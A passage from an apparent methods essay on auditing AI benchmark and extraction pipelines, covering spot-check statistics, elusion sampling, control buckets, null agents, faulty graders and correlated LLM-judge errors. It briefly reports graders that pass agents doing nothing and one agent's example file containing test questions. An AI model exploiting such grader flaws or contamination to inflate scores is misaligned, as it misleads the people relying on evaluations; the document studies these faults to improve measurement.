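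Refusals are easy to count because each one comes with an error message. Responses that break off early are harder to detect, because the model can seem to have failed to reach an answer. The lost reasoning setting is harder still to detect, since every response is complete and well formed. The researchers noticed it only because they had run all three settings and could compare them.

These faults also affect some models more than others. Providers served GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, noticeably worse than they served the established Qwen3. People most want to see new models ranked, but early scores may reflect a provider's initial problems serving them. This probably affects open models more than closed ones, which evaluators can usually reach only through the developer or its partners. Some of the variation in scores is also due to chance. Epoch AI found that the same model scored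 anywhere from 74% to 80% under different prompts and settings, and repeated runs of one setup covered the same range.

### How people discovered the errors

Most of these corrections began with a score that looked too low compared with another figure. LLaMA's score was compared with the one in its paper, DROP scores with the average on older benchmarks, and Qwen's score with the base model's score and the results Qwen's developers had reported. Evaluators check providers similarly, by trying to reproduce a known score. A mismatch shows only that something may be wrong, and someone then has to read the raw responses to find the cause.

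People could read the models' outputs because the leaderboards had published them. A user found the overlong DROP responses independently of Hugging Face's staff by looking at the code and at Mistral 7B's response to the first question. *UTBoost* relied on patches that agents' developers had made public, and had to leave out agents whose patches were not public.

The researchers found the fault in SWE-bench's parser because they were adding tests and needed the parser to count them. The fault had raised scores, and developers have little reason to complain about patches that passed. Errors that raise scores may generally last longer than errors that lower them, though one case is weak evidence for that.

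Waiting for complaints can also bias the corrections. If maintainers investigate only the scores that fall short of a developer's claims, nearly all of their corrections will be upward, and most will benefit well-known models with attentive users. Hugging Face partly avoided this by re-evaluating every model. Its investigation started with Qwen, but the full re-evaluation also showed how much extraction errors had lowered DeepSeek's scores.

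Nobody can calculate from the known cases how often leaderboards are wrong. Five known faults could be all that exist or only one in a hundred. A fault is more likely to become known if it is large, if it lowers the score of a popular model, or if the raw responses are public. Private leaderboards may have the same faults, but outsiders can't check them. People also rarely publish checks that found nothing wrong, so the number of sound leaderboards is unknown too. Berriche and colleagues found faults in all eight of the benchmarks they audited, but those were all about cybersecurity. To estimate the rate for leaderboards in general, researchers would need to take a random sample, get access to the stored responses, and audit every leaderboard in it, whether or not its scores looked odd.

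## What human spot checks catch

Few teams have time to audit a whole pipeline, so most have someone spot-check a random sample of the results against the source. If the sample contains no errors, the team trusts the rest.

If a share p of all items is wrong, the chance that n random items are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean sample:

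highest plausible error rate ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons who had never had a particular complication, provided the sample was larger than 30. By the same rule, if a spot check finds no errors in 100 items, the error rate could still be as high as 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 items without an error.

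A small spot check leaves wide uncertainty even when the reviewer agrees with nearly every finding. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited AI scribes, programs that write a doctor's notes from a consultation. Language models identified 618 errors, and a physician checked 21 of them and upheld 20. That is 95%, with a confidence interval from 77% to 99%. A second clinician upheld 12 out of 12, and that interval still starts at 76%.

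### Sampling each party separately

In the earlier example with three speakers, the pipeline credited 40 of A's forecasts to C, which put C ahead of B. A random sample of 50 from all 600 forecasts would include at least one of those 40 about 97% of the time, enough to show that something was wrong. On average, the sample would contain three or four misattributed forecasts, and the team might report that 93% of the records were right.

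That figure is accurate for the whole collection, but 29% of C's list is wrong and the other two lists contain no errors. Only about 12 of the 50 sampled forecasts would come from C's list. If three of those were wrong, C's true error rate could be from 9% to 53%.

Drawing 17 forecasts from each list takes only one more check and reduces the chance of missing the problem from 3% to 0.2%, but the estimate for C is still rough. Drawing 50 from C's list alone would narrow the range to about 18–42%. Separate samples help most with short lists. About a third of the time, a general sample of 50 would include none of the forecasts from a guest who made 12 of the 600.

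*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, points out that the 3/n rule also works for subgroups. In that case, n is the number of checks in the subgroup. If a hundred checks spread evenly over ten parties find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 30% for each party, compared with 3% overall.

How many checks a party needs depends on its lead. The observed scores in the example are 80% for A, 60% for C and 55% for B. Suppose that a share s of C's list really came from A and that those forecasts are as accurate as A's others. C's true score is then:

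(60 − 80s) / (1 − s)

This falls to B's 55% when s is 20%, so fifteen clean checks of C's list would rule out this explanation for C's lead. If C had scored 56%, a stray share of 4% could explain the lead, and ruling that out would take 75 clean checks.

If the samples are the same size, the team has to weight each party's error rate by the length of its list to get the rate for the whole collection. A plain average of the three true rates would be 9.5%, but the collection's actual error rate is 6.7%.

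### Reading the discarded material

A check that starts from extracted records measures precision, not recall, so it can't show how many items the extractor missed. It can still find some of them. A forecast credited to the wrong person is also missing from the right person's list, and a checker who listens to the minute around an extracted forecast may hear another that has no record. But missed forecasts that happen to be near extracted ones aren't a random sample of all missed forecasts, so they can't be used to estimate how often the extractor misses one.

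Lawyers have the same problem when one side in a lawsuit has to hand over its relevant emails. They search millions of documents for agreed terms, and nobody reads the documents the search leaves behind, which they call the null set. The *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018), from the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, defines elusion as the fraction of these discarded documents that are relevant. Reviewers estimate it by reading a random sample of the null set.

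That case concerned the price of a drug, and the manufacturer objected that reading such a sample would be expensive. The court replied that some relevant documents would certainly be missed, that sampling was the way to find out how many, and that the manufacturer had given no evidence of the cost. The other side had proposed a 95% confidence level and a margin of error of two percentage points, which requires a sample of about 2,400 documents.

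A tiny elusion rate can still mean that a search missed most of the relevant documents. Favro, a court-appointed special master, ruled on such a case in 2023 in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*. A company in a patent dispute had handed over 54 emails after a set of searches. It then read 2,397 of the roughly 590,000 documents left over and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. Favro applied this rate to all the leftover documents, which had grown to 662,502, and estimated that about 530 relevant ones remained, almost ten times as many as the searches had found. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 2,000.

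A new search term then found 28 more documents, all relevant and none in the sample. The sample covered only 0.4% of the pile, so it would miss all 28 about nine times out of ten even if the team had done everything correctly. Favro nonetheless took the miss as a reason to doubt the elusion test. The targeted search found missing documents with much less effort, but it gave no estimate of how many were left.

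Lawyers often sample only the null set (the documents a search didn't return) because relevant documents are rare. A random sample of the whole collection has to be very large to include enough of them, according to *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* from ACEDS, an association of electronic evidence specialists. However, ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling the null set alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers accepted and rejected. Suppose a search returns 100 documents and misses 20 relevant ones. Assuming all 100 are relevant, recall appears to be 100 out of 120, or 83%. If only 60 of them are relevant, recall is 60 out of 80, or 75%.

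For a benchmark, the null set consists of the responses that the extractor couldn't read. The BenchHub researchers sampled this set after their repair. A podcast has no such set, but a team can divide the recordings into one-minute stretches and pick some at random. A person then lists every forecast in each selected stretch before looking at what the extractor recorded.

The team should grade the missed forecasts too, because a ranking depends on whether right and wrong forecasts are missed at different rates. Measuring that difference takes a lot of reading, since the team would need more than 300 right forecasts and 300 wrong ones for each party to tell a capture rate of 90% from one of 85%.

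### Comparing two independent searches

Another way to estimate the missing items is to search the same material twice. Suppose a machine finds 80 forecasts in some episodes, a person finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The machine found 40 of the person's 50, so its recall is about 80%. If its 80 forecasts are 80% of the total, about 100 exist:

estimated total = 80 × 50 / 40 = 100

The two lists together contain 90 different forecasts, so about ten are on neither list. Allowing for chance alone, the total could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 90 to 120.

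The method assumes that the machine is as likely to find a forecast the person missed as one the person found. That is often false, because a plainly worded forecast is easy for both. Suppose there are really 140 forecasts, 50 plain and 90 veiled, and the two searches find these numbers:

| Forecasts | Machine | Person | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 plain | 50 | 35 | 35 |
| 90 veiled | 30 | 15 | 5 |
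| All 140 | 80 | 50 | 40 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula still gives 100, and the team would think it had missed ten forecasts when it had missed 50. The estimate is too low when the same items are hard for both searches, or when the person sees the machine's list first, since that increases the overlap. If each search is good at finding what the other misses, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high.

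The figures for the 1921 medical directory show how hard such an estimate can be to interpret. The combined machine table had 124,477 records, the manual transcription had 124,167, and 122,032 of them matched. The formula implies that both missed only about 43 physicians. If the machine and the transcribers missed the same smudged entries, the real number is higher. But a physician whose name the two sources spell differently counts as two people, which makes the estimate too high. Dahl and colleagues don't attempt an estimate. They point out that nobody has observed the entries both sides missed, and they plan to settle the disagreements by checking the page images.

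Two machine searches are even less likely to be independent. Three of the five workflows in that study started from the same commercial text recognition, so Dahl and colleagues treat agreement among them as weaker evidence than agreement among separate readings.

### How reliable the checkers are

The 3/n rule assumes that the checker notices every error in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of treatments, advises readers to ask how thorough the detection was when they see a report of zero events. If a checker catches a share d of the errors, the limit becomes 3/(n × d).

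*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If a reviewer who catches a third of errors finds none in 100 items, the true error rate could still be as high as 9%. Someone who compares one record at a time with its source will probably do better than a physician reading over a draft, but the experiment didn't test that.

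Human review removes many errors. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The paper adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. In Biro's experiment, however, the physicians caught omissions about as often as false statements. The gap seems much larger for language models. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), they caught 71–86% of the wrong entries planted in answer keys but only 10–15% of the deletions.

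People may also disagree about whether something is missing. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions. Six physicians had written their own notes on the same cases, and they left out the same item in 21 of their 36 notes. The audit also found one invention, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it when they edited the draft, and the least experienced one left it in.

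#### Accepting the answer on the screen

Checkers tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 paid online workers. In the main experiment, workers assigned themes to 200 quotes from community conversations about health and vaccines. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw labels suggested by a language model, and others did not.

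When people labeled quotes without GPT-4's suggestions, their majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When they saw the suggestions, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. The number of quotes labeled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. People also took longer with the suggestions, spending 66 to 79 seconds on each quote instead of 54, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful.

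Schroeder and colleagues then graded the same GPT-4 labels against both sets of human labels. The average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. A team that shows checkers the pipeline's answer and asks whether it is right could overestimate accuracy in the same way.

The effect is probably smaller for factual questions. Themes are open to interpretation, and some of the suggestions may have included something people had overlooked. It is easier to settle by listening whether Chamath made a forecast or read out somebody else's. Still, hiding the model's answer at first takes little effort. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled what texts reveal about their writers, annotators made their own judgment before they saw the model's. The comparison also exposed human mistakes, such as missing a clue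 that an Italian speaker was vegetarian.

#### Disagreement and faulty references

Two careful people can give different answers, especially to broad questions. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which raters scored 220 emergency department notes twice for overall quality, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.07. In their own project, clinicians used a written guide to grade how serious specific errors were. Language models had already graded the errors with the same guide, and the clinicians gave the same grade in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away. The two tasks differ too much to show that the guide caused the closer agreement, but a narrow question with written rules is a sensible choice for a spot check.

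The rules checkers follow also affect how many errors they find. When Fox and colleagues had a language model review the same 1,295 possible errors twice, it confirmed 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Human checkers might not vary that much, but a team that reports an error rate should also publish the rule its checkers followed.

The same audit shows why a high approval rate can be hard to interpret. The researchers mixed the confirmed errors with 13 that the models had rejected, and the clinicians didn't know which were which. The clinicians accepted all 13 as real errors, and 45 of the 46 items overall. Fox and colleagues explain that the models had often rejected real errors for being too minor, which is plausible. But the sample contained no items known to be false, so the approval rate is weak evidence that the clinicians would have rejected a false one.

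References written by experts contain errors too. For their study of omissions, Fox and colleagues compared 98 reference notes by clinicians, drawn from two collections, with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 discrepancies per note. In the first collection, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. The standard was strict, since a good note can leave out some of what a patient mentions, but a scribe that recorded those facts correctly could lose points for disagreeing with the reference. When a checker and a pipeline disagree, someone should therefore go back to the source before counting an error against either.

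### A plan for 200 checks

Suppose a team has time for 200 checks of the three-speaker ranking. The lists contain 360 forecasts for A, 100 for B and 140 for C. Assume that each speaker also has 400 one-minute stretches of speech from which the extractor recorded nothing. The team could divide its checks like this:

| Material | Checks | Division | If the checkers find no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
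| Extracted records | 60 | 20 per speaker | Up to 15% of a speaker's records could be wrong |
| Stretches with no record | 90 | 30 per speaker | Up to 10% of a speaker's stretches could contain a missed forecast |
| Second readings by another person | 20 | 10 records, 10 stretches | The two readers agree on all 20 |
| Reserve | 30 | Wherever the first results are unclear | Depends on where the team uses them |

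For each record, the checker first listens to the clip with the record hidden and writes down who is speaking and what they predict, if anything. The checker then opens the transcript, speaker label, extracted record and verdict, in that order, and notes the first one that is wrong. Each check covers every stage, so the team doesn't need a separate sample for each one.

Twenty records per speaker is enough to test C's lead, because the test needs 15 error-free records. If the pipeline has made the errors in the example, about six of C's 20 records will belong to A, and the team will know that the list needs repair. A single error among the 20 is harder to interpret, because C's error rate could then be as high as 22%, just above the 20% that would explain the lead. The team could use the reserve to check 30 more of C's records. If all 30 were correct, the upper limit on C's error rate would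 fall to about 9%.

The stretches without records get more checks because missed forecasts are harder to measure. Suppose the checkers look at 30 of B's 400 stretches and find one missed forecast in each of three. That suggests 40 missed forecasts across all 400, with a plausible range of about 14 to 100. With 40 missed forecasts, B's true score could be anywhere from 39% (if all 40 were wrong) to 68% (if all 40 were right). The team can grade the three it found, but three grades are too few to narrow that range much.

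With 200 checks, the team can find out whether C leads B because of misattributed forecasts, but probably not whether C leads because forecasts were lost unevenly across speakers. A's first place is safer. Even if each speaker had 40 missing forecasts, with all of A's wrong and all of C's right, A would still lead C by 72% to 69%. Any further reading should therefore go to the stretches from B and C.

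## Control buckets with known answers

Human checks are slow because somebody has to work out the correct result for every item in the sample. A team can avoid that work by adding items whose correct result it already knows and checking how the pipeline handles them. The idea is old, but "control bucket" is a working name for such a group, not an established term.

Laboratory scientists use positive and negative controls. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a search for compounds that stop bacteria from forming a protective film. The researchers also test an antibiotic that always prevents the film (the positive control) and leave some samples untreated (the negative control). If film forms despite the antibiotic, or doesn't form in the untreated samples, the results for the new compounds may be unreliable.

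In 2010 Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen recommended negative controls for detecting hidden differences between the groups in a health study, according to OHDSI's *Method Validity*, a guide to research with health records. For example, today's air pollution can't cause yesterday's deaths, so a study that finds such an effect has a flaw. Political scientists and economists call similar checks placebo tests, though Hunter and colleagues warn that researchers use all these terms inconsistently. Seeded test items are also similar. For example, a company may mix questions with known answers into a data-labelling job to check its workers.

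### What each control exposes

| Control | Correct result | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Planted items | The pipeline finds all of them | Dropped items |
| Empty or irrelevant inputs | No records | Invented items |
| A party absent from the source | No items for that party | Misattribution |
| Duplicates | The same score each time | Instability |
| A visible "unassigned" group | Scored and unassigned items add up to the total | Silent discarding |

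A planted item tests only the steps it passes through. Pasting forecasts into a podcast transcript tests the extractor but not the transcription or the speaker labels. To test the whole chain, a team could splice in recorded clips of the hosts from episodes that the pipeline hasn't processed. The team has to remove the planted forecasts before it calculates the ranking.

Empty inputs are easy to score, because any output is wrong. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) tested Whisper on 200 sounds and found that it invented text for 11.6% of ten-second clips and 62.3% of 30-second clips. A control bucket of ten-second clips would therefore have greatly understated how often Whisper invents text for longer ones. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* varies the type of sound instead, with 42 clips of room tone,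 600 of music and 1,168 of other noises.

An extractor also needs to be tested on irrelevant inputs, such as a conversation where a host describes past events or reads out someone else's odds. The made-up responses that led xFinder to answer questions itself were this kind of control.

An episode that one host missed is a ready-made control for misattribution. The team leaves the absent host on the list of possible speakers and counts the forecasts the pipeline credits to them. If there are four among 200, at least 2% of the forecasts are attributed to the wrong person. The true share may be much higher, because this control can't detect swaps between the hosts who were there.

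Duplicates show whether the pipeline gives the same result twice. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, used a test environment only if repeated grading gave the same verdict. A parser can make the same mistake every time, so near-duplicates can reveal errors that exact duplicates miss. For example, a team can submit the same answer in bold and in plain text and see whether both get the same score.

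The "unassigned" group keeps failures visible, but it isn't strictly a control, because nobody knows the right results for its items. In *Harness or Model?*, every result is labeled "ungraded" until a grader returns a verdict. The first full round of grading produced 85 grader errors, which the team traced to a full disk. The team regraded 114 suspect results and got no further errors. If the program had recorded the 85 errors as failed tasks, a storage problem would have looked like bad programming. A team should report the size of the unassigned group for each ranked party.

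### Six planted items lost out of 40

Suppose a team plants 40 forecasts in a set of podcast episodes, and the pipeline loses six. It found 34 of 40, so the estimated recall is 85%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples that Berriche and colleagues also use, gives the plausible range:

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the share found (0.85), n is the number planted (40), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The range for recall is 71% to 93%. If the pipeline also extracted 600 real forecasts and invented none, an estimate of 85% implies that it missed about 106, but the number could be from about 45 to 245. Planting 160 forecasts and losing 24 would narrow the range for recall to 79% to 90%.

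The interval accounts for chance but not for the possibility that planted forecasts are easier to find than real ones. People who write test items tend to write clear ones, and the extractor's designer may have built it with the same kind of sentence in mind. In the earlier example of two searches, the machine found every plain forecast but only a third of the veiled ones, so its recall was 57%. If the team had planted 31 plain forecasts and nine veiled ones, we would expect the same machine to find all 31 plain ones and three veiled ones, or 34 of 40. The team would report a recall of 85%, and the true figure of 57% would be well outside the interval.

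Reporting recall separately for plain and veiled forecasts lets the team weight the two rates by how common each type is in real episodes. But the team has to estimate that mix from the recordings, and people overlook veiled forecasts too. Planting real forecasts that someone found by listening is safer than planting invented ones, though listeners also miss veiled forecasts when collecting them.

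### A score from error messages

In their cybersecurity audit, Berriche and colleagues found a failure that a simple control would have exposed. The SecEval benchmark limited each response to five tokens, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so it rejected all 2,189 requests before any question reached the model.

The evaluation program saved the error messages as if they were the model's responses. Its extractor then searched them for the letters A to D and compared those it found with the answer key. A few happened to match, so GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. When the researchers raised the limit to 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

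Including an error message in a control bucket would have revealed the fault before the run, because the extractor should find no answer in such a message. Counting rejected requests would also have revealed it. Duplicates would probably not have helped, since the service would have rejected the same request every time.

A score of 0.3% for a leading model is so low that someone was likely to investigate. A partial failure would be harder to spot. If the service had rejected a random tenth of the requests, GPT-5.4 would have scored about 73%, which would look ordinary.

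### Agents that do nothing and solutions that must pass

Benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, have two natural controls. One is a null agent, which does nothing and should fail, and the other is a reference solution, which does the task correctly and should pass.

τ-bench, which tests agents on customer requests to an airline and a shop, shows why the null agent is useful. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the grader checks that the customer database hasn't changed. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* points out that an agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged. It passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks.

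This can distort a ranking as well as raise scores. An agent that often gives up passes the impossible tasks by default, while an agent that tries to help and changes the wrong record fails them.

The same paper introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, under which benchmark designers should provide a reference solution and report how trivial agents score. Six of the ten benchmarks it assessed had a reference solution. Only GAIA reported a trivial agent's score, and that agent was a search engine.

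Both controls appear in several benchmarks from 2026. In *Anchor* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the reference solution got full marks on all 300 tasks and the null agent got zero on every one. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a test of repairing faulty computer systems, repeats both controls in every experiment to detect tasks that have stopped working properly. The null agent in *MultiVerse* (2026) passed none of 397 tasks.

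These results rule out only the crudest faults. *Navital Gym* (2026), a set of tasks from Indian business life, also tests agents that always refuse or always give the most common answer. Its customer-service tasks require a reason for each decision, so an agent can't pass by refusing without reading the order. The agent that always gave the most common answer solved 13% of these tasks. But on a public set of tax tasks, a careless program that read everything but made two kinds of mistake scored 80%. That set may barely separate careful agents from careless ones, a weakness that testing an agent that does nothing could not have revealed.

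Near misses make harder controls than empty solutions. *MLOps-Bench* (2026) rejects empty solutions as unrealistic and uses plausible but faulty ones, such as code that adds the requested function but doesn't check its input. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the official graders of several benchmarks on correct solutions with one line or one action removed. It makes sense to use null agents too, since doing nothing passed more than a third of τ-bench's airline tasks.

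### A faulty grader that changed the leader

A null agent can also expose faults in how a team runs a benchmark. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Junjie Chen (2026) ran four agents through 4,320 customer-service sessions on τ-bench. The benchmark's grader finds the correct final state of the database by resetting the database and running the reference solution in it. It doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards.

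Chen's program regraded each session after it had ended, which meant comparing the reference solution with itself, so a session in which the agent changed nothing and said goodbye passed the database check. The benchmark's own program avoids this problem because it records the agent's result before the reset.

Chen repaired the scores by replaying each agent's recorded actions in a clean database.

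| Agent | Original score | Corrected score | Original rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 4 | 4 |

The fault had raised every model's score by 24 to 34 points. DeepSeek had ranked first only because the fault raised its score more than those of the two models that now lead. The gap between those two is within the margin of error, so the new leader is uncertain, but both are clearly ahead of DeepSeek.

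### Why a ranking can be wrong when every control passes

Controls test only for faults their designer thought of. Chen deliberately put faults into graders and ran eight checks on them, including a null agent, a reference solution and an answer with an acceptable alternative spelling. The checks caught 54 of the 57 cases in which the fault demonstrably changed the grader's behaviour. In 15 cases, only the null-agent control detected the fault. But Chen designed both the faults and the checks, so the detection rate for unexpected faults could be much lower.

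The three misses were the same fault in three settings. The grader suppressed its internal errors, so the check for such errors never received one and recorded "not applicable". Every check also missed another fault, which was not one of the 57 cases. The grader looked for a required number anywhere in the agent's reply, so it would accept 540 when the answer was 54. None of the controls contained a number that was nearly right.

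Zhang and colleagues look for such gaps by deleting one check from a grader and seeing whether any of their control solutions gets a different verdict. If none does, the controls weren't testing that check.

Errors can also cancel out. *Negative controls*, a paper on their use in epidemiology, warns that a control can appear unbiased because two biases offset each other. If a team plants 40 forecasts and gets 40 records back, the pipeline may still have lost six and invented six, so the team has to match the records to the planted forecasts one by one.

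An extractor can find every planted item and still make more errors on some of the ranked parties than on others. If every planted answer in a benchmark reads "Answer: C", for example, the extractor may find them all but miss the answers of a model that puts the letter in bold. *Negative controls and how to use them* advises epidemiologists to choose controls that are subject to the same hidden influences as the thing they are studying. Here, that means planting answers in each model's style for a benchmark, or forecasts in each host's voice for a podcast.

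The planted items should also include right and wrong ones, so that the team can compare how many of each the pipeline loses. Small buckets can't measure this well. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the extractor captures 90% of host B's right forecasts and 70% of the wrong ones. If a team planted 20 of each for B, it would expect to get back 18 right and 14 wrong. But a gap at least that large would occur nearly a quarter of the time even if the extractor captured both kinds at the same rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the team would need about 60 of each for B alone.

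Preparing that many is a lot of work, but the team can reuse them whenever it changes the pipeline. It should hold some back, because an extractor adjusted until it finds every planted forecast may be no better at finding real ones.

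## What second models, automatic checks and statistical correction can repair

Spot checks and control buckets test only some of the items in a run, but a program can check all of them. The simplest automatic check is whether each step's output has the right format. This catches broken files but misses correctly formatted files that lack most of their content.

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned work shift logs into summaries for the next crew. It gave a language model the whole log and asked for the whole summary in JSON, a structured data format. Every output was valid JSON, but none had content in every required section. A crew reading an empty section could not tell whether the shift had been quiet or the model had omitted events.

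The engineers checked every field in the summary and found that the log already contained the values for over half of them, including times, severity levels and record numbers. In their new design, ordinary software copies those values, and the model only makes judgments, such as which section a record belongs in. Each judgment includes the number of the record it refers to. If the model returns a different value for a copied field, the program keeps the log's value and notes the conflict.

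The share of complete summaries rose from 0% to 47%. In a run of 15 logs, every incomplete summary came from a shift where the operator had logged no system conditions. The engineers then made the program list what it had checked and note that it had found nothing, and the share rose to 73% and later to 100%. Much of the last improvement therefore came from labelling gaps rather than recovering lost events. Those labels are useful, but a summary with a record in the wrong section would still pass the test. The logs were also synthetic, so real ones may cause other failures.

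### Comparing the output with the source

Unlike format checks, the checks in the next table use the source, or at least make it easier for a person to consult it.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search for each quote in the transcript | Quotes that the extractor made up | Genuine quotes that aren't forecasts |
| Compare the items entering and leaving each step | Records lost between steps | Forecasts that the extractor never recorded |
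| Link each score to its passage in the recording | The step where a wrong score began | Everything, unless somebody follows the link |

The podcast pipeline's invented forecast about Trump's election would pass the quote search because Jason did say the quoted words. The OpenAI revenue forecast would also pass, even though Chamath was reporting someone else's forecast. Lost and duplicated records can cancel out in a total, so each record also needs a permanent number that the program can follow from step to step.

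Quote searches can also discard good items. The pipeline in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) ignored differences in capitals, spacing and quotation marks, and rejected any record whose quote it still couldn't find in the source text. Its rules for accepting quotes were one reason it missed information. Teams should therefore keep rejected records and read a sample of them.

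### What agreement between graders measures

The podcast project's two graders agreed on 89% of right-or-wrong verdicts. One of them must have been wrong on each of the other 11%, so their error rates average at least 5.5%. The true average could be much higher, because both could also be wrong where they agreed.

The 89% agreement rate also applies only to grading. Suppose the speaker step credits one of Friedberg's forecasts to Jason. Both graders receive the forecast with Jason's name on it, search for what happened, and agree that it came true. Jason gets the credit, and the agreement rate goes up. If the extractor misses a forecast, neither grader receives it, so it doesn't affect the rate.

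Gun expresses this with a short formula. For a numerical result, each system's output is:

output = true value + shared error + the system's own error

Subtracting one system's output from another's removes the true value and any error they share, leaving only the difference between their separate errors. No measure based on such differences can therefore detect the shared error. The same holds for yes-or-no results.

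Gun had four language models search 15,600 annual reports by US companies for debt covenants with numerical limits. A debt covenant is a condition in a loan agreement, such as a cap on the borrower's debt relative to its earnings. A keyword program selected the passages to search, about 12% of a typical document, and all four models read the same ones.

Gun then changed one shared rule, so that limits found in attached loan contracts counted as well as those in the report itself. The share of filings with a limit rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points for every model, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. Agreement rates therefore barely reflected the rule change, even though including the contracts also reduced the increase in disclosed limits between 2000–2006 and 2020–2025 from about 13 points to under 8.

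Other language models then read a sample of the filings in full. When all four models had found a limit, the readers confirmed it in 138 of 140 filings. When all four had found none, the readers still found one in 16 of 220 filings, which implies an error rate of about 5% after adjusting for how Gun drew the sample. All 16 misses came from rules the four models shared, such as which passages they received and which clauses the prompt requested.

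The 5% rate depends on a broad definition of a covenant limit, which the prompt only partly covered. With a narrower definition, the rate is about 1%. The readers were also language models, and any mistakes they shared with the original four would make the rate look too low.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Giving each model the source separately removes some shared errors, but the models may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

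Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since two models that correctly answer a question with a faulty key both count as wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) uses agreement between models to look for such questions. On 134 questions, 8.9% of a benchmark for models that read images, all the readable answers from three models matched each other but not the key. However, when two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time. The audit therefore uses agreement to decide which questions people should check first, not to change the key automatically.

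Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one statement follows from another. A standard formula converts a group of judges into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more similar judges can't raise the result above 1/r, or about 2.6.

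On the 319 questions where all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Majority voting did not clearly improve on the best single judge, scoring 72.0% against 71.8% on one dataset and 77.7% against 84.2% on another. But Kohli identified the best judge using the correct answers, which a team normally doesn't have. The test also deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so the judges' errors may be more independent on clearer material.

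Asking one model the same question repeatedly has the same weakness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions and found that a model's agreement with itself was only sometimes a good guide to correctness.

Disagreement between the two systems still helps find cases that a person should review. A team should also send that person a random sample of the cases where the systems agree. To test the speaker labels, the second system has to start from the recording, not from the first system's records.

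### Searching the logs

A log of what each step received and returned can reveal faults that don't show up in final scores. Agent logs are often too long for people to read in full, so researchers have started using language models to search them.

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran 21,730 tests of AI agents across nine models and nine benchmarks. They searched part of the logs with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to look for behaviour described in a written rule. They found this way that one agent's example file for τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, contained questions from the test. They discarded the results of that agent's runs, which had cost $1,000.

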